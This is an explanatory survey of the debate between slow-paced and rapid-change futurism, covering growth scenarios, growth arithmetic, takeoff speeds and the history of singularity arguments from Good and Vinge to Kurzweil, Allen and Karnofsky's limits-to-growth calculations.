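# Slow-paced and rapid-change futurism: the arguments for focusing on radical transformation within a few decades

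## What do slow-paced and rapid-change futurism each claim?

*Futurism*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines futurism roughly as speculation about future technologies and social trends, near or distant. One of the deepest disagreements among futurists is about pace. Slow-paced futurism is the view that technology and society will keep changing at about the pace of recent generations, so that a radical transformation of human life, if it comes at all, will take a century or more. Rapid-change futurism is the view that a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution is likely enough within a few decades to deserve priority now. Today, most people who expect rapid change expect it to come from AI.

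"Slow-paced futurism" and "rapid-change futurism" are descriptive labels that few people apply to themselves, and other writers use different terms for the distinction. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate over AI into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", a division they present as a stylised contrast. The skeptics in particular are not an organised camp. Some have rival forecasts, while others think that nobody can usefully forecast technology over the long term, and so reject rapid-change futurism without being slow-paced futurists. The slow-paced outlook often goes without a name because so many institutions take it for granted. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies*, an image of "Continued Growth", with ever-rising production, affluence and technical progress, underlies nearly all of contemporary business, government,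 media and education.

### Two descriptions of 2060

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes long-run economic scenarios that illustrate the slow-paced view fairly well. *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off* (Guillemette, 2025) describes one in which world economic growth falls from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s and 1.3% after 2050. Growth slows because the working-age population grows less and because emerging economies have less catching up to do as they approach the productivity of the richest. Growth in output per person falls from about 2% a year now to 1¼% by mid-century. On those figures, the world economy in 2060 is about twice as large as today's, and the average person is perhaps 70% richer. China still has the largest economy, India is a few years from overtaking it, and the climate is still warming.

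The OECD built these scenarios to study climate policy, not to address the debate about AI, and they project economic output rather than daily life. Still, little in that world would be unfamiliar to someone from 2025. The consulting firm BCG addresses the debate directly. BCG's *Beyond Tomorrow* grants that predictions of a future almost beyond imagination, including Elon Musk's, could come true, but judges that the path to 2050 will probably stay "recognizable and not far beyond historical norms". In the four scenarios that BCG (2026) published, the world economy grows by between 1.8% and 5% a year, reaching 1.6 to 3.4 times its present size by 2050. Even the fastest-growing scenario describes a richer version of a familiar world, with three- or four-day working weeks in some regions.

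A rapid-change futurist would describe 2060 very differently, or would decline to describe it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra told Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, that she sees a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She thinks of it as 10,000 years of progress arriving in 25. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Some rapid-change futurists take seriously the possibility of nanofactories, which would build objects molecule by molecule, and Dyson swarms, clouds of solar collectors around the sun. If they are right, such things could be decades old by 2060. People who expect this much change have trouble filling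 in the details. Following the writer Vernor Vinge, some speak of a technological singularity, a point beyond which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world too much for earlier people to foresee.

### The arithmetic of growth

Much of the gap between these pictures comes from different growth rates. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. When that percentage stays the same, growth is exponential, because each year's increase adds to the base for the next. An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large as it began. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage when the rate is small.

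Steady growth of 2% a year is exponential, even though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". At 2%, an economy doubles in 35 years and reaches about 2.7 times its original size in 50 years and about 7 times in 100. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and reaches nearly 14 times its original size in ten, which would take about 130 years at 2%.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years | Where the rate appears |
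|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 54 years | 1.1 times | World economy after 2050, in the OECD scenario |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | World output per person today |
| 2.9% | 24 years | 1.3 times | World economy today |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | The fastest of BCG's scenarios |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | The usual threshold for "explosive growth" |

Explosive growth means that the world economy grows by about 30% a year or more. That is roughly ten times the present growth rate of total output and fifteen times the present rate of output per person. From 2025 to 2060, the economy would double at a steady 2% and grow almost ten thousandfold at a steady 30%. The rapid-change view doesn't require 30% growth to last that long. A single decade of it, followed by a return to ordinary growth, would produce more growth than a century at 2%.

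"A century in a decade" has become a common way to describe rapid change. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses it for a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The two are only roughly equivalent, since an economy grows about 6.2-fold in ten years at 20% a year and about 7.2-fold in a hundred years at 2%. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, apply the phrase to technology rather than output. Forethought's newsletter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which every scientific, intellectual and technological development that readers would expect by 2125 at the old pace happens within ten years.

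Output and technology may not advance together, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, warns that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, may be a poor guide to the changes people care about. If advanced AI raised world GDP a hundredfold, we could not tell from that figure alone whether people had settled other star systems, learned to copy a brain into a computer, or become able to build far worse biological weapons. Measured GDP growth could even fall during full automation. The growth figures are therefore best treated as a rough common scale, useful because both sides can state forecasts in them.

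### Terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets a much higher bar for "strong AGI", which requires systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper. These differences affect forecasts. Cotra observes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind. Their forecasts then seem to leave a long gap between AGI and anything more dramatic, but part of that gap exists only because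 they define AGI more loosely.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Rapid-change futurists most often discuss reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, writes that one round of improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next, and that the process may repeat many times. If each round also came sooner than the last or brought a larger gain, the system's abilities could grow rapidly and at an accelerating rate, which people call an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee one, since the rounds might also become harder and the gains smaller.

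### Size, timing, abruptness and priority

A person who says that AI will "change everything soon" is making separate claims about how large the change will eventually be, when it will begin, and how abruptly it will then unfold. A forecast alone doesn't determine whether people should put the next few years ahead of other concerns.

The two sides partly agree about how large the change will be. The Asterisk essay brought together three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology". All of them agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as the Industrial Revolution led machines to take over most physical ones. *AI 2027* also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, but it predicts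 an even larger change within a decade or so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual change, like the spread of electricity, and think humans will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Predictions of when AGI will arrive differ by more than a century. The author Martin Ford asked 18 people for their estimates for a book. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled in 2019 that he had answered 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300. In the same book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029. Brooks does expect machines of this kind, so his far future might be as strange as Kurzweil's, only centuries later. At the early end of the range, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives AI companies a good chance of building smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. It shares several authors with *AI 2027*.

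Cotra thinks much of the disagreement is now about how quickly the world would change after AGI arrives. Ten years ago, she recalls, people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today even many who worry little about AI catastrophe expect AGI within ten years, but they also expect it to change the physical world very slowly. She says some people see AGI as the next innovation that lets the richest economies sustain 2% growth "a little while longer", while others expect something like first contact with a far more advanced species.

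She proposes measuring abruptness against the average rate of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring. On what she calls the classic "fast takeoff" view (takeoff being the passage from AGI to superintelligence), AI improves itself beyond human comprehension within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces, in months or even days, inventions that would have taken humans centuries. On the "slow takeoff" view, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories to make chips and the other equipment that AI runs on. The acceleration is more gradual and people can see it coming, but the world still becomes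 unrecognisable within years. The skeptics she describes expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name for a rapid-change position. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling currently takes about 25 years. The forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that listeners hear "slow" and conclude that the change is far off. A smooth takeoff might well come sooner than a sharp one, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. A late takeoff can also be quick. One commenter on the post imagines that superintelligence requires about 10^34 computing operations and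 that the first AI able to transform the economy requires about a third as many. Both would then be a long way off, but superintelligence could arrive only a year after the first transformative AI.

Not everyone accepts that one can mix these answers freely. The essay *The future will be weirder than that*, addressed to animal-welfare advocates, allows only two plausible futures: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It rules out a middle course in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is close to that middle course, but they conceded in the Asterisk essay that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology, though they doubt this will happen. Epoch AI separates two steps that the animal-welfare essay treats as one. AI might quickly surpass human experts,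 but how long it would then take to build a Dyson swarm is a separate question, and Epoch AI finds very little work on it.

The case for giving priority to rapid change needs both a forecast and a reason to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that very fast progress would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions, some of them early, and that preparation should therefore start now. If every such decision could wait until the change was plainly under way, even a high probability of rapid change would give much less reason to act in advance. Someone who gives rapid change only a one-in-five chance might still put the next decade first because the stakes are so high, and would count as a rapid-change futurist on the definitions above. BCG also treats a radical break as possible but unlikely, but it advises business leaders to plan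 for the more likely futures instead.

Slow-paced futurists also make a claim about priorities. In *Why Slow Matters*, Treder (2010) argued that if progress is slow and indirect, new technologies will not make poverty, disease and climate change vanish, so people should work on these problems now with the tools they have. He agreed with his opponents that the expected pace of change ought to affect what people do today.

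People who share a forecast can still give opposite advice. *AI 2040* recommends an international deal to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Change would still be rapid in this "slowdown". By the mid-2030s, output would be growing by about 100% a year and just 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview page from 80,000 Hours. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, also thinks it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive in under 20 years. But he told Wiblin in another interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses that come first from the public.

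## How did the argument between the two begin?

In 1750 a French student, Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, gathered historical evidence that humanity had been improving, mostly through science and technology. He concluded that it would "go on advancing, although at a slow pace, towards greater perfection", as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction recounts. Slow-paced futurists still make roughly this argument, but with growth rates added.

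Two centuries later, Herman Kahn contributed a method and a more ambitious forecast. At RAND, a think tank that the US Air Force created after the Second World War, he wrote "scenarios", plausible stories about the future that made military planners confront their own assumptions. In *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson describe how planners at Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, which left the company better prepared for the oil embargo of 1973–74. In Kahn's own optimistic scenarios, economies grew rapidly all over the world. Business leaders and politicians found these scenarios easy to accept, perhaps because they promised more of what the post-war decades had brought.

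In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler predicted, according to Treder's summary, that by 2000 the speed of change would leave ordinary people in a state of "shattering stress and disorientation". This was a claim about how quickly people can adapt, and it did not require any machine to be smarter than a person.

### Good's machine and Vinge's deadline

The British statistician I. J. Good had already given a different reason to expect a break with the past. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the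 machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this estimate. His main argument, which describes the process now called recursive self-improvement, also leaves open how large each gain would be and how long it would take.

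Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His description of the machine has proved more accurate than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reinforcement, much as a child does, and would need to be very good at using ordinary language. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, though he also allowed that it might make the human race redundant.

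Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science and wrote science fiction, turned Good's argument into a dated forecast. His first printed piece on the Singularity appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

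Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. Besides AI, he considered other routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent by working closely enough with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. To explain why progress would then speed up, he compared humans with other animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows because they have to try things out in the world, whereas humans can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still might achieve in a century what people had expected to take a million years.

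The word "singularity" was already in use in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann talked of ever-accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essential part, and without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This also separates him from Toffler, because a society could be full of bewildering new products and still be far from a singularity in Vinge's sense.

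Vinge also considered that he might be wrong, either because machine minds were impossible or because single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would probably think of the result as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. If the Singularity was possible, he expected it to happen whatever governments did, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. But he wrote that small things can set off an avalanche, and that people still had the freedom to establish the initial conditions.

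Some early critics accepted this picture but doubted that change would go so smoothly. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued from physics that any singularity disappears once the equation includes "a simple resistive term", and that the real world always has one. Machines break, power fails, and most of humanity would not take part. This is a fair reason to expect slower progress, but the contributor gives no estimate of how much slower, so the delay could be a few years or a century.

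### The 10,000-year answer

The computer designer Danny Hillis felt the same acceleration as Vinge and responded by proposing to build a clock that would tick once a year for 10,000 years. He complained that people had talked throughout his life about what would happen by the year 2000, so the future seemed to shrink by one year every year. In *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) attributed this partly to the three zeros in the date. He also mentioned graphs of population, carbon dioxide and computer memory per dollar, which all seemed to shoot upwards towards "The Singularity" just after the turn of the century.

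Hillis and the writer Stewart Brand became the first co-chairs of the Long Now Foundation, established in 1996 to build the clock and a library to go with it. The foundation's *The Clock and Library Projects* blames technology, markets, elections and multitasking for a "pathologically short attention span", and proposes to encourage responsibility over a "long term" of at least centuries. Another board member, Peter Schwartz, suggested the figure of 10,000 years because agriculture and civilisation began about that long ago. The founders thought that people should care about the distant future, which is compatible with almost any forecast of how soon the world will be transformed.

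Brand answered Vinge directly in "The Singularity", a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. He argued that the prospect of a singularity changes behaviour, whether or not one occurs. He thought people stop planning for anything decades away because they regard it as unknowable. They also come to admire haste, and call conduct "swift and decisive" that they would once have called reckless. Brand found the Singularity frightening and assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", partly by giving early warning and building in correctives.

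The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick thought this was no answer at all. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Stewart Brand's The Clock of the Long Now*, Broderick (2001) complained that Brand could see a tsunami coming and intended to sit it out. He added that Hillis had described the Singularity and then gone on to plan his clock "with no further argument". Broderick had a point, since neither Brand nor Hillis gave a reason to think that the Singularity would not come. But Brand's worry about behaviour still holds, because if people neglect the long term in expectation of a singularity that never arrives, the neglect will still have done harm.

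Brand's book also divides civilisation into layers that change at different speeds. Saffo and Brand (2015), in *Pace Layers Thinking*, list them from fastest to slowest as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The idea grew out of a discussion about how long "now" lasts. According to *Tech Forum*, the technology writer Esther Dyson proposed that it lasts a day on the stock exchange, a season in fashion and a decade in demographics. In Brand's diagrams, collected in Dubberly Design Office's *Pace Layers Models* (2022), the fast layers innovate and absorb shocks, while the slow ones remember and stabilise.

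In Brand's account, consumer electronics belong to one of the faster layers, so anyone who judges the pace of history by them will overestimate how quickly everything else changes. But Brand meant the layers to describe how a healthy society works, and they don't settle the main question, which is whether governance and culture, slow while humans did all the thinking in them, would stay slow if machines did much of it.

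### Two talks at the Long Now

The foundation brought the dispute into its own seminar series in June 2004, when the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling attacked Vinge's idea. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called it an "end-of-history notion" that was becoming dated, because it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Although computer networks had accelerated wildly, water networks had not. He thought the argument relied on leaving "intelligence" undefined, which made it easy to "divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. He said the atomic bomb had also seemed to open a new era, but had since blended in with the world's other tools and problems.

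The remark about 2005 was premature, because Vinge's window was only about to open. The water networks are a better example and fit Brand's layers, but they concern how far rapid change would spread, not whether machines will outthink people. Sterling's sharpest criticism was about conduct. He mocked believers who had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph" and so saw no need to motivate voters or raise money. But he also said he worried about human cognition "becoming industrialized", and he went through ways of slowing an approaching singularity, from a Nobel Prize for scientists who give up dangerous research to a world government with intense surveillance.

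Vinge spoke in the same series in February 2007 and spent most of his talk supposing that he was wrong. He did this deliberately, using a method derived from Kahn's. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) had advised computer specialists not to "buy a single grand projection" but to work out a variety of credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) began with the difficulty of discussing the Singularity at a seminar on long-term thinking. Vinge said events after it would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If it didn't happen, planning more than fifty years ahead might matter a great deal. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He also expected it to be abrupt, answering "About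 four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around.

"Unimaginable" does not obviously imply "impractical". People may be unable to picture a future world and still influence which version of it they get, as Vinge himself had suggested with his avalanche comparison. A singularity would ruin detailed plans for life after it, but it might make the choices just before it unusually important.

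All of the slow futures in the talk begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never learn to make proper use of their hardware. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Some projects at the FBI and the US tax authority had already failed this way. Customers then have less reason to buy faster computers, so manufacturers stop hurrying to make them. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails before chips reach any physical limit. Materials research then stagnates, partly for lack of new generations of computers. Vinge joked that in 2040 nerds in old people's homes would be wandering around asking what had happened to the Singularity. Unlike many defences of slow change, this one gives a definite chain of causes, though the whole chain depends on software failing first.

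What follows could go in three directions:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear standoff and mutually assured destruction. They fight the war in one "bad afternoon", and the survivors gradually dwindle to extinction.
- In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion, and education, hope and communication make people wiser. Vinge recommended research into longer, healthier lives here and in most of the other scenarios, on the grounds that people who might still be alive in 500 years would naturally care about them.
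- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" salvage lost tools. Vinge thought this the most probable of the three.

Only the Golden Age looks much like the steady improvement that Turgot expected, and Vinge found it much less plausible than the Wheel of Time. He did not find a slow forecast reassuring, because nuclear weapons would still exist and nobody would have superhuman help in dealing with them.

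He proposed self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as insurance against all this. Humanity has only one civilisation to observe, he argued, so it cannot safely find out which mistakes are fatal. Scattered settlements could survive a disaster on Earth and, over the centuries, learn from one another's histories. The obstacle was the cost of reaching orbit, which he put at $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, no lower than in 1980. He urged people to reject any major programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut that cost at least tenfold. He added that settlements would probably matter after a singularity too, which makes them one of the few proposals from this period whose value does not depend on who is right about the pace of change.

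### Kurzweil's law and Allen's brake

Ray Kurzweil made a broader case for rapid change than Good or Vinge had. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. He predicted, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he wrote.

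The assumption behind that figure is less extreme than the figure sounds. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the century contains about 20,500 years of progress at the starting rate (10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024)). At a constant rate it would contain 100. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on whether the doubling continues.

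Individual technologies run into limits, so believers in continued acceleration usually argue that new technologies will take over from old ones. Brand's chapter reproduces a 1994 slide by Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft in which a more powerful technology replaces each earlier one, and each replacement comes sooner than the last. The slide shows how acceleration could outlast any one technology, but it does not establish that a successor will arrive in time.

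Kurzweil attached dates to his law. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he expects human-level AI by 2029 and expects humans to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. He calls this merger the Singularity, but he meant something milder by the word than Vinge did. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kevin Kelly, one of the Long Now's founding board members, that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity. He wrote that seeing past the horizon is difficult rather than impossible, so on that reading long-term thinking would still have a point, though it would be harder.

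In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the 2045 date in the magazine *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate one, or create an equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had only begun to understand it.

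Allen and Greaves expected progress in understanding the brain to slow down because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, and the harder it becomes to understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a full diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. The complexity brake directly challenges Kurzweil's law. Both sides agree that knowledge accumulates, but Kurzweil thinks each advance makes the next one come faster, while Allen and Greaves think that in brain science each advance uncovers more work.

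Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. Kurzweil argued that the brain's basic design must be simpler than Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes after compression. He also argued that engineers could use the brain's methods without copying it in every detail, a point that also appears in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

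The argument from the genome is not very strong, since a short set of instructions can produce something extremely hard to understand. The point about borrowed methods has held up much better. Allen's brake slows people who are trying to understand a brain, but engineers can get useful abilities by training a large network on examples, without understanding how a brain produces those abilities. In 1965, Good suggested that a neural network might learn the meanings of words without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. The language models of the 2020s came about in much this way.

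### In defence of slowness

Some critics of Kurzweil worried more about what his readers might neglect than about his dates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AI, molecular robots and eternal life in a century. But he thought these were less likely than "the nerd community" believed, and that the possibility did not excuse ignoring war, poverty, disease and climate change.

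In 2010, Treder made the same case for focusing on present problems and explained why he thought people overestimate the pace of change. He wrote that authors have known since the nineteenth century that readers like an exciting future close enough to live in. The film *2001* showed a hotel-like space station and thriving bases on the Moon by that year. When such visions don't come true, people repeat them with a later date. He also objected that those who wait for technology to rescue them behave as if they were the last generation, and he expected political conflict to continue despite any new technology.

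A list of failed predictions is good evidence that people tend to exaggerate, but it can't show how fast technology will move, and some of Treder's examples were fiction. His moral argument is strong against people who expect a utopia and do nothing. It is weaker against people who share Good and Vinge's fear that machines might make humanity redundant or extinct, because that fear gives them a reason to act early.

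*The Slow Future!*, an unsigned and undated essay on a University of Iowa Libraries blog, takes the longest view of all. It probably dates from about August 2012 or later, because it mentions the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars that month. The essayist accuses Kurzweil, along with pessimists such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, of assuming that every part of life will change as fast as microchips. Evolution and the climate work over far longer periods. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for perhaps 200,000. Even in medicine, researchers have to analyse genomes, run tests and develop therapies, then deal with regulation and a cultural backlash. "You will not live to be 200 years old," the essayist writes twice. Like Brand, the essayist pictures several timescales running at once, and includes food security and climate change among the problems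 people must deal with now.

The medical example is the most persuasive because it names steps that each take time. The appeal to geology is weaker, since a process that takes millions of years can be understood after a few decades of study, as the movement of the continents was. The analogy with sea travel also supports the essay's case less than it seems to. The essayist suggests that today's space probes may be like the reed boats in which people first crossed the sea some 50,000 years ago, at the start of an equally long journey. But by the essayist's own account, ocean travel only began to transform civilisation about 500 years ago, so nearly all of the change came in the last hundredth of that time.

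## Can growth at today's rate simply continue?

World output has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and slow-paced futurists mostly expect it to keep growing at that rate or slightly slower. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls this outlook "Business As Usual" in *This Can't Go On* (2021). Under this outlook, the world changes noticeably every decade, but people can usually take a few extra years to adapt without serious consequences. He argues that people should find the expectation of continued growth strange, because growth at this rate is only a couple of centuries old and can't last very long by the standards of history.

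Karnofsky's main calculation adapts one by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) argued that the economy could not sustain its current growth rate for another ten thousand years. *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) quotes the passage in which he supposed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 over those ten thousand years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Karnofsky used a lower growth rate of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries, because world growth also includes poorer countries catching up.

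### Checking the numbers

An economy that grows 2% a year for 8,200 years ends up 1.02^8,200 times its original size. The base-ten logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, and 8,200 times that is about 70.5, so the multiple is 10^70.5, or about 3 × 10^70.

To calculate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky started with a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun. He multiplied this by the Sun's mass (2 × 10^30 kg) and divided by the mass of a hydrogen atom (1.67 × 10^-27 kg). Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so the result, 5.4 × 10^69, is an overestimate. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

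Mistakes in these inputs make little difference. At 2% a year the economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so a galaxy with ten times as many atoms would allow only 116 more years of growth. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use a lower mass for the galaxy and count only about 6.5% of it as ordinary matter. Their figures imply roughly 10^68 atoms, which makes the date about 200 years earlier. They also point out that reaching the far side of the galaxy would take at least about 60,000 years, even at the speed of light. The matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, which any constant percentage growth eventually overtakes.

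The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011). He started from world energy use of 12 trillion watts and assumed growth of 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it conveniently equals a factor of ten every century. The Sun emits about 3 × 10^13 times as much energy as people use, so at that rate they would need its entire output in under 1,400 years. Needing the output of all the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would take another eleven factors of ten, or 1,100 more years. Karnofsky adds these to get 2,500 years. Nuclear fusion on Earth would not help, since the reactors would eventually have to outshine the Sun. Murphy's point was that his own assumptions were "deeply flawed", which he showed by working out where they lead.

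Computing would reach a limit even sooner because it has grown faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that if computing power doubled every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach its theoretical maximum in about 250 years.

| What grows | Rate | Limit | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 400 years |
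| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The output of every star in the galaxy | About 2,500 years |
| Computing | Doubling every two years | The maximum for a one-kilogram computer | About 250 years |
| World economy | 2% a year | One present-day world economy per atom | About 8,100 years |
| World economy | 30% a year | The same | About 610 years |
| World economy | 100% a year | The same | About 230 years |
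| World economy | Doubling every month | The same | About 20 years |

### Stagnation, explosion and collapse

Karnofsky plots the same historical data on two charts. The first begins in 1950 and looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so he extends it with a single dotted line. The second begins in 5000 BC. Its line is jagged and steepens until it is nearly vertical, and several dotted lines extend it in different directions. He calls the second chart "the whole story" and the first a tiny slice of it.

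The dotted lines stand for three kinds of future:

- In stagnation, growth slows until the economy reaches something like its maximum size, and people argue over how to divide what there is.
- In an explosion, growth accelerates until the economy doubles every year, month or even hour, perhaps because AI or digital copies of people do most of the work. It then runs into the limits quickly.
- In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilisation or sets it back so far that it never regains today's growth rate.

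Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of the three outcomes, because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating. He cites a curve, fitted to past growth by his colleague David Roodman, that reaches infinity this century. He acknowledges that the charts don't show the threat of collapse.

He also argues that this century is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. If growth of 2% can last at most another 8,200 years, no more than about 82 further centuries can grow this fast, unless the economy shrinks and regrows along the way. If civilisation lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, this century would be in the top 1% for growth.

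The ranking is sound, but it supports rapid-change futurism less than it may seem to. Eighty centuries is longer than the whole period on Karnofsky's second chart. The argument implies that our era is unusual, but it doesn't distinguish this century from the next several dozen. Karnofsky relies on separate arguments about AI to do that.

### Growth in value and growth in matter

According to *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* in The New Atlantis, the economist Kenneth Boulding joked that only a mad person or an economist could believe in endless growth "in anything physical" on a finite planet. The broadcaster David Attenborough likes to tell the joke without the word "physical". Smith (2024) objects to his version in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, arguing that economic growth is growth in the value of what people produce, and that it often uses fewer resources than before.

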